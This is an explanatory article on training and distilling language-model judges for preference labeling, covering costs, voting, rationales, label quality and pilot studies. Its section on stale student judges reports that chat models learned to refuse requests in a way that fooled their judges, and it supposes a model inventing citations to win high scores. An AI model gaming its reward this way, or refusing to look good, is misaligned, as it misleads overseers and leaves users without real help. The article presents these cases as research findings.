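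In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a teacher that was expensive because of its procedure rather than its size. For each comparison, a Llama 2 70B judge listed criteria, evaluated the responses on each criterion separately, and merged the results. This procedure cost five to six times as much as an ordinary verdict. They kept the comparisons on which the judge picked the same winner with the responses in either order, and trained the same Llama model to give that verdict directly.

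Averaged over the eight categories of MT-Bench, the untrained model agreed with experts 58 percent of the time and the full procedure 66 percent. A student trained on the full procedure's verdicts reached 72 percent, close to GPT-4's 74 percent, while writing only a few tokens. A student trained on the model's ordinary verdicts reached only 61 percent, so most of the gain came from using the full procedure as the teacher. On grade-school math, however, Yu and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model to give answers without the intermediate steps.

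### When the student should write a rationale

A direct labeler would likely struggle with math, because it has to find an error without writing anything down. In a comparison test by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a rationale helped the student imitate its teacher even on general requests. The table shows how often the student, Qwen3 8B, picked the same winner as the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B.

| | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
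|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After training | 90.0% | 94.8% |

The rationale cut the trained student's disagreements with its teacher nearly in half. In a related test where students scored single responses from 0 to 9, the rationales averaged 982 tokens, which cost $0.0005 at Haiku's standard output price. That is five times the assumed price of a complete student label.

A larger direct labeler can be an alternative to a smaller student that writes rationales. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the teacher's scores, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 79.9 with 43-token rationales, 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with 982. A 14-billion-parameter student without rationales scored 87.8, and 89.7 when the teacher supplied written criteria for each prompt. The teacher writes those criteria once per prompt, however many responses the student scores.

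#### RM-R1's training on rationales

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, started by training small judges on about 8,700 rationales from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger model saw which response was right and explained why. The student then learned to reproduce the explanation and the verdict, with the loss

loss = −Σ ln P(next token, given the comparison and all earlier tokens)

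A rationale has far more tokens than a verdict, so most of this loss comes from the wording of the explanation. A student can lower it by imitating the teacher's style without learning to judge well. Chen and colleagues also warn that such students overfit to patterns in the examples, so their method adds reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The resulting judges write weighted criteria for chat requests, but solve math and coding problems before evaluating the responses.

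The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5 percent on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 78.8 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that reward models need to reason, but a scalar model released soon after weakens that conclusion.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models with up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million comparisons. The best one averages 91.9 percent on RM-R1's three benchmarks, ten points higher than RM-R1. The papers report different scores for some of the same models, but the differences are much smaller than ten points. RM-R1 used fewer than 100,000 training comparisons, so the quantity and quality of the data probably mattered more here than whether the model wrote a rationale.

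Liu, Zeng and colleagues began with 40 million public comparisons with labels of varying quality and corrected about a million of them in eight rounds. In each round, they trained a scalar model on labels from language models and tested it on a set that people had checked with search engines and other tools. A program then fetched unverified comparisons similar to the ones the scalar model had performed less well on. It fetched eight for each comparison the model got wrong, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, for each one where the model gave the right response a probability p above one half. For example, it fetched three when p was 0.7.

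A group of strong language models labeled the comparisons that the program had fetched, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. Each model voted several times, and the researchers merged the results across models. The trained scalar model first checked the existing labels on the remaining tens of millions of comparisons, and the language models judged only those where its preference differed from the label. A second scalar model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

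Voting by language models contributed little without the human labels. In a test of the first round, filtering new comparisons by the models' votes raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Putting similar human-labeled examples in the models' prompts raised the score 0.9 points above what their labels achieved without the examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak as judges, so stronger ones might contribute more.

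The best scalar model trained on the 26 million comparisons scored 77.3 percent on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, compared with 67.0 percent for J1 70B with 32 votes. Training on so many public comparisons may have given the scalar model an advantage on this kind of data. Its shortcomings relative to a judge that reasons are clearer on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
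|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork scalar model, 8B | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |

The scalar model did better on knowledge and about equally well on math, but much worse on logic and code. A job with many coding comparisons could use a reasoning judge for those and the student for the rest.

### Errors that the student shares with its teacher

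A student learns its teacher's systematic errors more easily than its random ones. If the teacher tends to rate padded responses higher, thousands of labels will train the student to favor length. A random error on one comparison has less effect, because similar comparisons will mostly have the right label. Extra votes from the same teacher won't correct its bias toward padding, because they share that bias.

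*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured a similar effect in a model that solves math problems. Training the model on its own solutions that matched its majority answer raised its score on a math benchmark by 1.5 points. Training on solutions that matched the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 points from using the correct answers. Each figure comes from a single training run. For judges, using several teachers costs less in distillation than in ordinary voting, because they label only the sample. In the break-even example, two more teachers at the same price would add $1,000.

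In the main test of Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the language models cost 29 to 357 times as much as the two direct labelers, Jev and the Decider, but Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 tests and the Decider in 5. The direct labelers also make many of the same errors as the expensive judges. The language models repeated 86.5 percent of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with the 47.9 percent expected if the errors were independent.

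The training records don't show that the direct labelers learned these errors from a teacher model. The Decider is a version of Qwen3.8 27B trained on 626,033 examples, of which 530,103 come from a collection of public datasets. Its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. One of the judges in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a smaller model from the same family. But Perplexity doesn't disclose how many examples are artificial, and Jev's makers disclose nothing about its training data. Models can also share errors because they learned from similar text, or because the instructions left out a rule that the human raters followed.

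The records also cast doubt on one of the Decider's best results. The Decider matched 63.1 percent of the human ratings in HelpSteer2, while the best language model matched 54.6 percent. But the Decider's training data included HelpSteer2 labels, and always guessing the same ratings would have matched 60.0 percent.

### How a student goes stale

A fixed student can also become less accurate as the chat model trains. The student learns from responses written before that training begins. Reinforcement learning then moves the chat model toward whatever the student scores highly, even where those scores are wrong in ways the original responses didn't reveal. For example, if good responses in the sample usually cited sources, the student may give high scores to a chat model that has learned to invent citations.

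Liu, Yu and colleagues trained chat models on scores from students that gave no rationale. Most of the chat models eventually got the student's highest score, 9, for nearly every response, while the teacher's scores for the same responses rose at first and then fell. Larger students delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original chat model. Testing the 14-billion-parameter student on older responses hadn't revealed the problem, because its scores matched the teacher's well on those.

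Old training data can't fully explain the decline. Students trained on the teacher's rationales learned from the same set of responses, yet the teacher's scores kept rising when the researchers used these students to train chat models. The higher scores didn't mean the chat models were better for users, because the models had learned to refuse requests in a way that fooled the teacher too. Students that wrote rationales without having been trained on the teacher's led to the same decline as direct labelers.

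A developer can avoid a stale student by having the judge score responses during training. In Lee and colleagues' test, described earlier, summaries from this approach were preferred to those from training through a student 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after an adjustment for length. The preference may come from the student's staleness, information lost in distillation, or the judge's different task, since it scored single summaries during training and compared pairs when labeling data for the student. The judge and student were the same size, and the judge gave its scores without a rationale, so distillation saved little computation. It would save much more with a large judge that writes rationales.

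If the student stays in use, the teacher can label a random sample of the chat model's newest responses after each round. With 500 comparisons and 90 percent agreement between student and teacher, the standard error is 1.3 points, so a four-point drop in agreement would be a clear warning. At $0.01 per label, this check costs $5. Some of the sample needs human labels too, in case the chat model has learned to produce responses that both the student and the teacher misjudge.

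Retraining costs much more than checking. In the million-comparison example, retraining the student four times, with 10,000 new teacher labels each time, would raise the cost of distillation from $1,595 to about $5,990. That is still 40 percent less than having the teacher label everything.

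## Deciding when to stop buying judge compute

Before labeling a million comparisons, a developer can run a small pilot to measure how much the labels improve with extra votes. If the votes help, the developer still has to ask whether the money would be better spent on something else, such as additional comparisons, human labels or more candidate responses.

### A pilot with 16 votes per comparison

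1. Pick 400 comparisons at random from the job and have people label them.
2. Run the judge 16 times on each comparison, eight times in each order, and store every verdict and its cost.
3. Draw one of the 16 votes at random for each comparison and calculate human agreement. Do the same with 2, 4, 8 and all 16 votes, half of them in each order, and count a tied vote as half right. Repeat the draws 1,000 times and average the results.
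4. For the error bars, draw 400 comparisons from the 400 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and recalculate each gain over one vote. The middle 95 percent of 1,000 such gains is the error bar.
5. Run greedy decoding once in each order.
6. Plot agreement against the price per comparison, with the greedy run as a separate point.

The human labels cost $400 at a dollar each. The votes cost about $15 with Sonnet 5.5 or $60 with Fable 5.2 at the discounted prices given earlier.

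For the earlier example with three groups of comparisons, the values on the curve would be 73.0, 73.0, 74.6, 74.9 and 75.8 percent. The curve is flat between one and two votes because a second vote can only confirm the first or cause a tie. A developer who tests only one and two votes might wrongly conclude that voting doesn't help.

A pilot of this size can detect only fairly large gains. A test is usually expected to detect a real gain four times out of five, which requires a gain of about 2.8 standard errors. In the three-group example, the gain from 16 votes has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the pilot can detect gains of about 2.6 points. The true gain is 2.8 points, just large enough. Detecting a one-point gain with the same spread would take about 2,700 comparisons. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 per task.

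Averaging over all 16 stored votes reduces the standard error to 0.9 points, from the 1.8 points it would be if the developer compared the 16-vote label with just one random vote per comparison. Averaging wouldn't help with the greedy run, which gives nearly the same verdict every time. If the 16-vote label differs from the greedy label on 10 percent of comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the pilot can detect only gains of about 4.4 points or more over greedy decoding.

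A better way to compare voting with greedy decoding is to run both on 4,000 unlabeled comparisons and have people label only those where the two disagree, since voting changes nothing where they agree. If they disagree on 400, and people side with the vote on 220 and the greedy run on 180, voting gains a net 40 correct labels out of 4,000, or one point. The standard error is 0.5 points, a third of what it would be if people labeled 400 comparisons chosen at random. Even before anyone labels the disagreements, their share limits how much voting could help. If voting changes 2 percent of the labels, it can't raise accuracy by more than two points.

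This method measures the gain but not the judge's overall accuracy, which still requires a random sample. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* also addresses how many cases people need to label and how to choose them. It determines the number using a statistical bound for one measure of agreement.

### More votes or more comparisons

If the pilot finds a gain, the developer can compare it with the value of labeling more comparisons. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a certain kind of response, a lead of 20 points. If random errors flip 30 percent of the labels, the lead shrinks to 8 points (54 to 46). The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the smaller lead takes (20/8)², or 6.25, times as many labels.

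In general, a label that is right with probability a is worth about (2a − 1)² correct labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this factor in *Provably Robust DPO* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. If a share ε = 1 − a of the labels is flipped, their guarantee requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with correct labels. The result assumes random flips and a simplified model, and it is a theoretical bound on the data needed, not a measurement.

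The next table applies the rule to a job in which creating a new comparison costs as much as four votes. The value columns show how many correct labels the results are worth for every 100 votes' cost. With n votes per comparison, that value is 100 · (2a − 1)² / (4 + n).

| Votes | Accuracy if every vote has p = 0.7 | Value | Accuracy in the three-group example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 3.20 | 73.0% | 4.23 |
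| 3 | 78.4% | 4.61 | 74.6% | 3.46 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.05 | 74.7% | 2.72 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 5.09 | 74.9% | 2.25 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 4.95 | 75.1% | 1.93 |

If every vote is right with probability 0.7, five to seven votes are best and give nearly 60 percent more value than one. In the three-group example, one vote is best, and three would be better only if a new comparison cost as much as about 13 votes. Real judges are usually closer to the three-group example.

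Adding a new comparison means paying for the judge to read it for the first time, even if the responses already exist. With Fable at the discounted prices, reading a 2,000-token comparison in both orders costs as much as 2.4 further votes.

A developer can also use the rule to evaluate a pilot's result quickly. Raising accuracy from 80 to 81 percent is worth as much as having 7 percent more comparisons. If the votes that produce this gain raise the total cost per comparison by more than 7 percent, the developer should label more comparisons instead.

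Another option is to correct for random errors during training, which requires no extra votes. If L is the ordinary loss for a label, Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

loss = [(1 − ε) · L(label) − ε · L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given. The test used a small model trained to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as with clean labels. In training through a reward model, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. The task was easy and the flips were random by design, so a real judge's errors would be harder to correct.

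### What repeated labeling did in earlier experiments

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied the choice between more labels per example and more examples when labels come from cheap human annotators. The experiments added random errors to the labels of 12 datasets with two possible answers, then trained decision trees on them. In the main test, each label was right 60 percent of the time, and a new example cost three times as much as one label. Buying five labels per example gave better models than buying one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This is consistent with the (2a − 1)² rule, under which five labels give about 67 percent more value than one for the same money.

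When new examples are free, the rule always favors one label per example, but Sheng and colleagues found cases where repeated labels were better. On a dataset of mushrooms, with labels that were right 60 percent of the time, relabeling the same 100 examples worked better than adding new ones. With labels that were right 80 percent of the time and only 50 examples to relabel, adding new ones was better. They explain that repeated labels help more once additional examples have stopped improving the model much. A developer can check for this by training reward models on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons. If accuracy has leveled off, spending on better labels is more promising than spending on more comparisons.

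Sheng and colleagues also tested how to choose which examples to relabel, starting with three labels for each. Relabeling all examples equally gave an average accuracy of 73.7 percent. Choosing examples with closely split labels gave 76.4 percent, while choosing those that the trained models were unsure about gave 78.8 percent. Combining the two criteria gave 79.5 percent. If the labels are used to train a reward model, that model's uncertainty could also help choose which examples to relabel.

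Repeated labeling worked better in these experiments than it would with one judge's votes, because every label had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Sheng and colleagues list correlated errors and examples of uneven difficulty as limitations, and both occur when one judge votes repeatedly.

### Errors that more data won't remove

The (2a − 1)² rule does not hold for settled errors. About 1.6 times as many comparisons can make up for 10 percent of the labels being wrong at random, but no number of comparisons can make up for labels that are wrong because the judge prefers padded responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly criticizes the common practice of applying self-consistency without modeling how the judge errs.

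Better labels become more important as the budget grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 on five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best with larger budgets. The thresholds depend on the tasks and prices, but extra weak labels are more likely to add little in a large labeling job.

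Correcting a cheap judge's bias can also be better value than paying for a stronger judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on finding the best few items in a list through pairwise comparisons. A cheap judge with a bias correction reached most levels of accuracy for less money than a frontier judge. Only the frontier judge found all the top items, at a cost of about $0.42, so it was worth paying for when the last few points of accuracy mattered. The savings depend on prompt length, hidden reasoning and current prices.

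### How many human labels a judge can replace

A developer who wants to know how often people prefer a new chat model can combine a few human labels with many judge labels. The estimate is

judge's average on all comparisons + average of (human label − judge label) on the human-labeled ones

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62 percent of 100,000 comparisons. People also labeled 1,000 of these, and on that subset the judge prefers the new model 60 percent of the time, while people prefer it 55 percent of the time. Subtracting the 5-point difference from 62 percent gives a corrected estimate of 57 percent.

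*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how many human labels such methods can save. With unlimited judge labels, each human label can count as at most 1/(1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. If the two models win equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, r² is (2a − 1)², the same quantity as before. In that case, 1,000 human labels are worth at most about 1,190 with a judge that has 70 percent agreement, 1,960 at 85 percent, and 5,260 at 95 percent.

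The paper's main result is that the savings factor can't exceed two when the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates. In its experiments on MT-Bench and a set of multiple-choice questions, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Extra votes are a poor purchase for evaluation. Raising the judge's agreement from 85 to 86 percent would increase the effective sample size of 1,000 human labels from about 1,960 to about 2,080. Collecting about 60 more human labels would give the same improvement for $60, at a dollar each. Six extra Sonnet votes on all 100,000 comparisons would cost about $1,260, even with both discounts.

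A judge with high agreement can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 percent agreement can overstate or understate a model's win rate by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true win rates differed by almost 30 points. A pilot should therefore check both how often the judge makes errors and whether those errors favor one model or style of response.

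### Generating more responses instead

Developers can also use judge compute to choose among more responses. A developer might generate ten responses to a prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest, to show users or to train the chat model. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how many responses to generate when the judge is flawed. In their paper, k is the number of candidate responses, each scored once, not the number of votes on a comparison.

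In their mathematical model, each response is a number, and the best response and the judge's favorite are two points on the same line. The program chooses among k random responses, with a higher probability for those closer to the judge's favorite. A *selection temperature* t, scaled by how much the responses vary, sets how strongly the judge's score affects the choice. At high temperatures, the best number of responses is about

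k = (4/3) · t\* / (t\* − t)

if t is below t\*, and more responses always help if t is above it. When the responses are centered on the best answer, t\* = 3(1 + D²), where D is the distance between that answer and the judge's favorite, in standard deviations of the responses.

Suppose t is 10. With a perfect judge, D is 0 and t\* is 3, so more responses always help. If the judge's favorite is two standard deviations off, t\* is 15 and the best number of responses is four. If it is three standard deviations off, t\* is 30 and the best number is two. With more responses to choose from, the program is more likely to find one that the judge overrates.

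Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar optimum when Llama 3 8B answered grade-school math problems and Mistral 7B scored the answers, though they describe the agreement with their theory as only qualitative. With a much better judge that checked each step, adding responses kept helping, but slowly. The exponents in their slides imply that doubling the number of responses reduced the error by about 12 percent for Llama and 4 percent for a small DeepSeek model.

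More votes on each response would give a steadier estimate of the judge's score, but they wouldn't bring the judge's top-scoring response closer to the best answer. A developer can check for this problem by having people rate the responses the judge selects from 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates. If the judge's scores keep rising while the human ratings fall, there are too many candidates.

#### Solving a problem again or checking the solution

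When a problem has a definite answer, a developer can skip the judge and take the most common answer among several solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared this with having a model check each solution several times and keeping the solution with the best average score. If each check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, generating S solutions and checking each V times takes as many tokens as generating S(1 + λV) solutions without checks. For the paper's trained checker, λ was 2, so generating four solutions and checking each 32 times took as many tokens as generating 260 solutions.

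Checking solutions worked as well as picking the most common answer, with a quarter as many solutions. But when the compute used for the checks was included, checking did worse at most compute budgets.

| Solver | Problems | Compute to match the best vote over solutions | Best gain from checking | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | High school competition math | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
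| Qwen 2.5 7B | High school competition math | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | High school competition math | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, with long reasoning | Harder competition math | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of the first set, it improved results by up to 30 percent relative to voting. On a harder competition, it nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score but needed 256 times the compute. When there is enough compute for both, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks. The fitted curves imply that ten times the compute should go toward 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

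For preference labels on math problems, this suggests a cheaper approach than judge votes. A model can solve the problem several times, and a program can pick the response whose answer matches the most common one. Singhi and colleagues didn't test this method on comparisons, and it wouldn't work for open-ended requests or when both responses reach the same answer.

### Whether better labels improve the chat model

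A pilot measures the quality of the labels, but the goal is usually a better chat model. Lee and colleagues tested whether better labels lead to a better model by training two summarization models, one on labels from their simple prompt (76.1 percent agreement) and one on labels from their detailed prompt with a rationale (78.0 percent). By the (2a − 1)² rule, the better labels were worth about as much as 15 percent more comparisons. People preferred the second model's summaries 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for length.

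The reward models ranked in the opposite order from the chat models, so a developer who chose labels by reward model accuracy would have ended up with the worse chat model. Lee and colleagues caution that two models are too few for a general conclusion. The labels also came from different prompts, so they may have differed in more than accuracy.

A much larger difference in accuracy had a smaller effect in another of their tests. The smallest PaLM 2 judge had only 62.7 percent agreement, so by the rule its labels were worth about a fifth as much as the largest judge's. Yet people preferred the model trained on the small judge's labels to the untrained baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the large judge's labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and after the length correction both figures were 59 percent. One possible reason is that 92,000 comparisons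 were enough even with poor labels. The measurements also vary. A model trained on labels from the large judge's best prompt beat the baseline 71 percent of the time in one evaluation and 67 percent in another.

Agreement with people can also be the wrong target. On harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues' reward model trained on AI labels matched human preferences slightly less often than the one trained on human labels. But raters considered 88 percent of responses harmless from the chat model trained using AI labels, compared with 76 percent from the one trained using human labels.

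For a large job, a developer can repeat this kind of test by training one chat model on single-vote labels and another on eight-vote labels for the same sample of comparisons, then asking people which model's responses they prefer. Detecting a 55 percent preference four times out of five takes about 780 human judgments, or $780 at a dollar each, plus two training runs. Going from two Fable votes to eight on a million comparisons costs about $49,000 with both discounts, so the test could easily save more than it costs.
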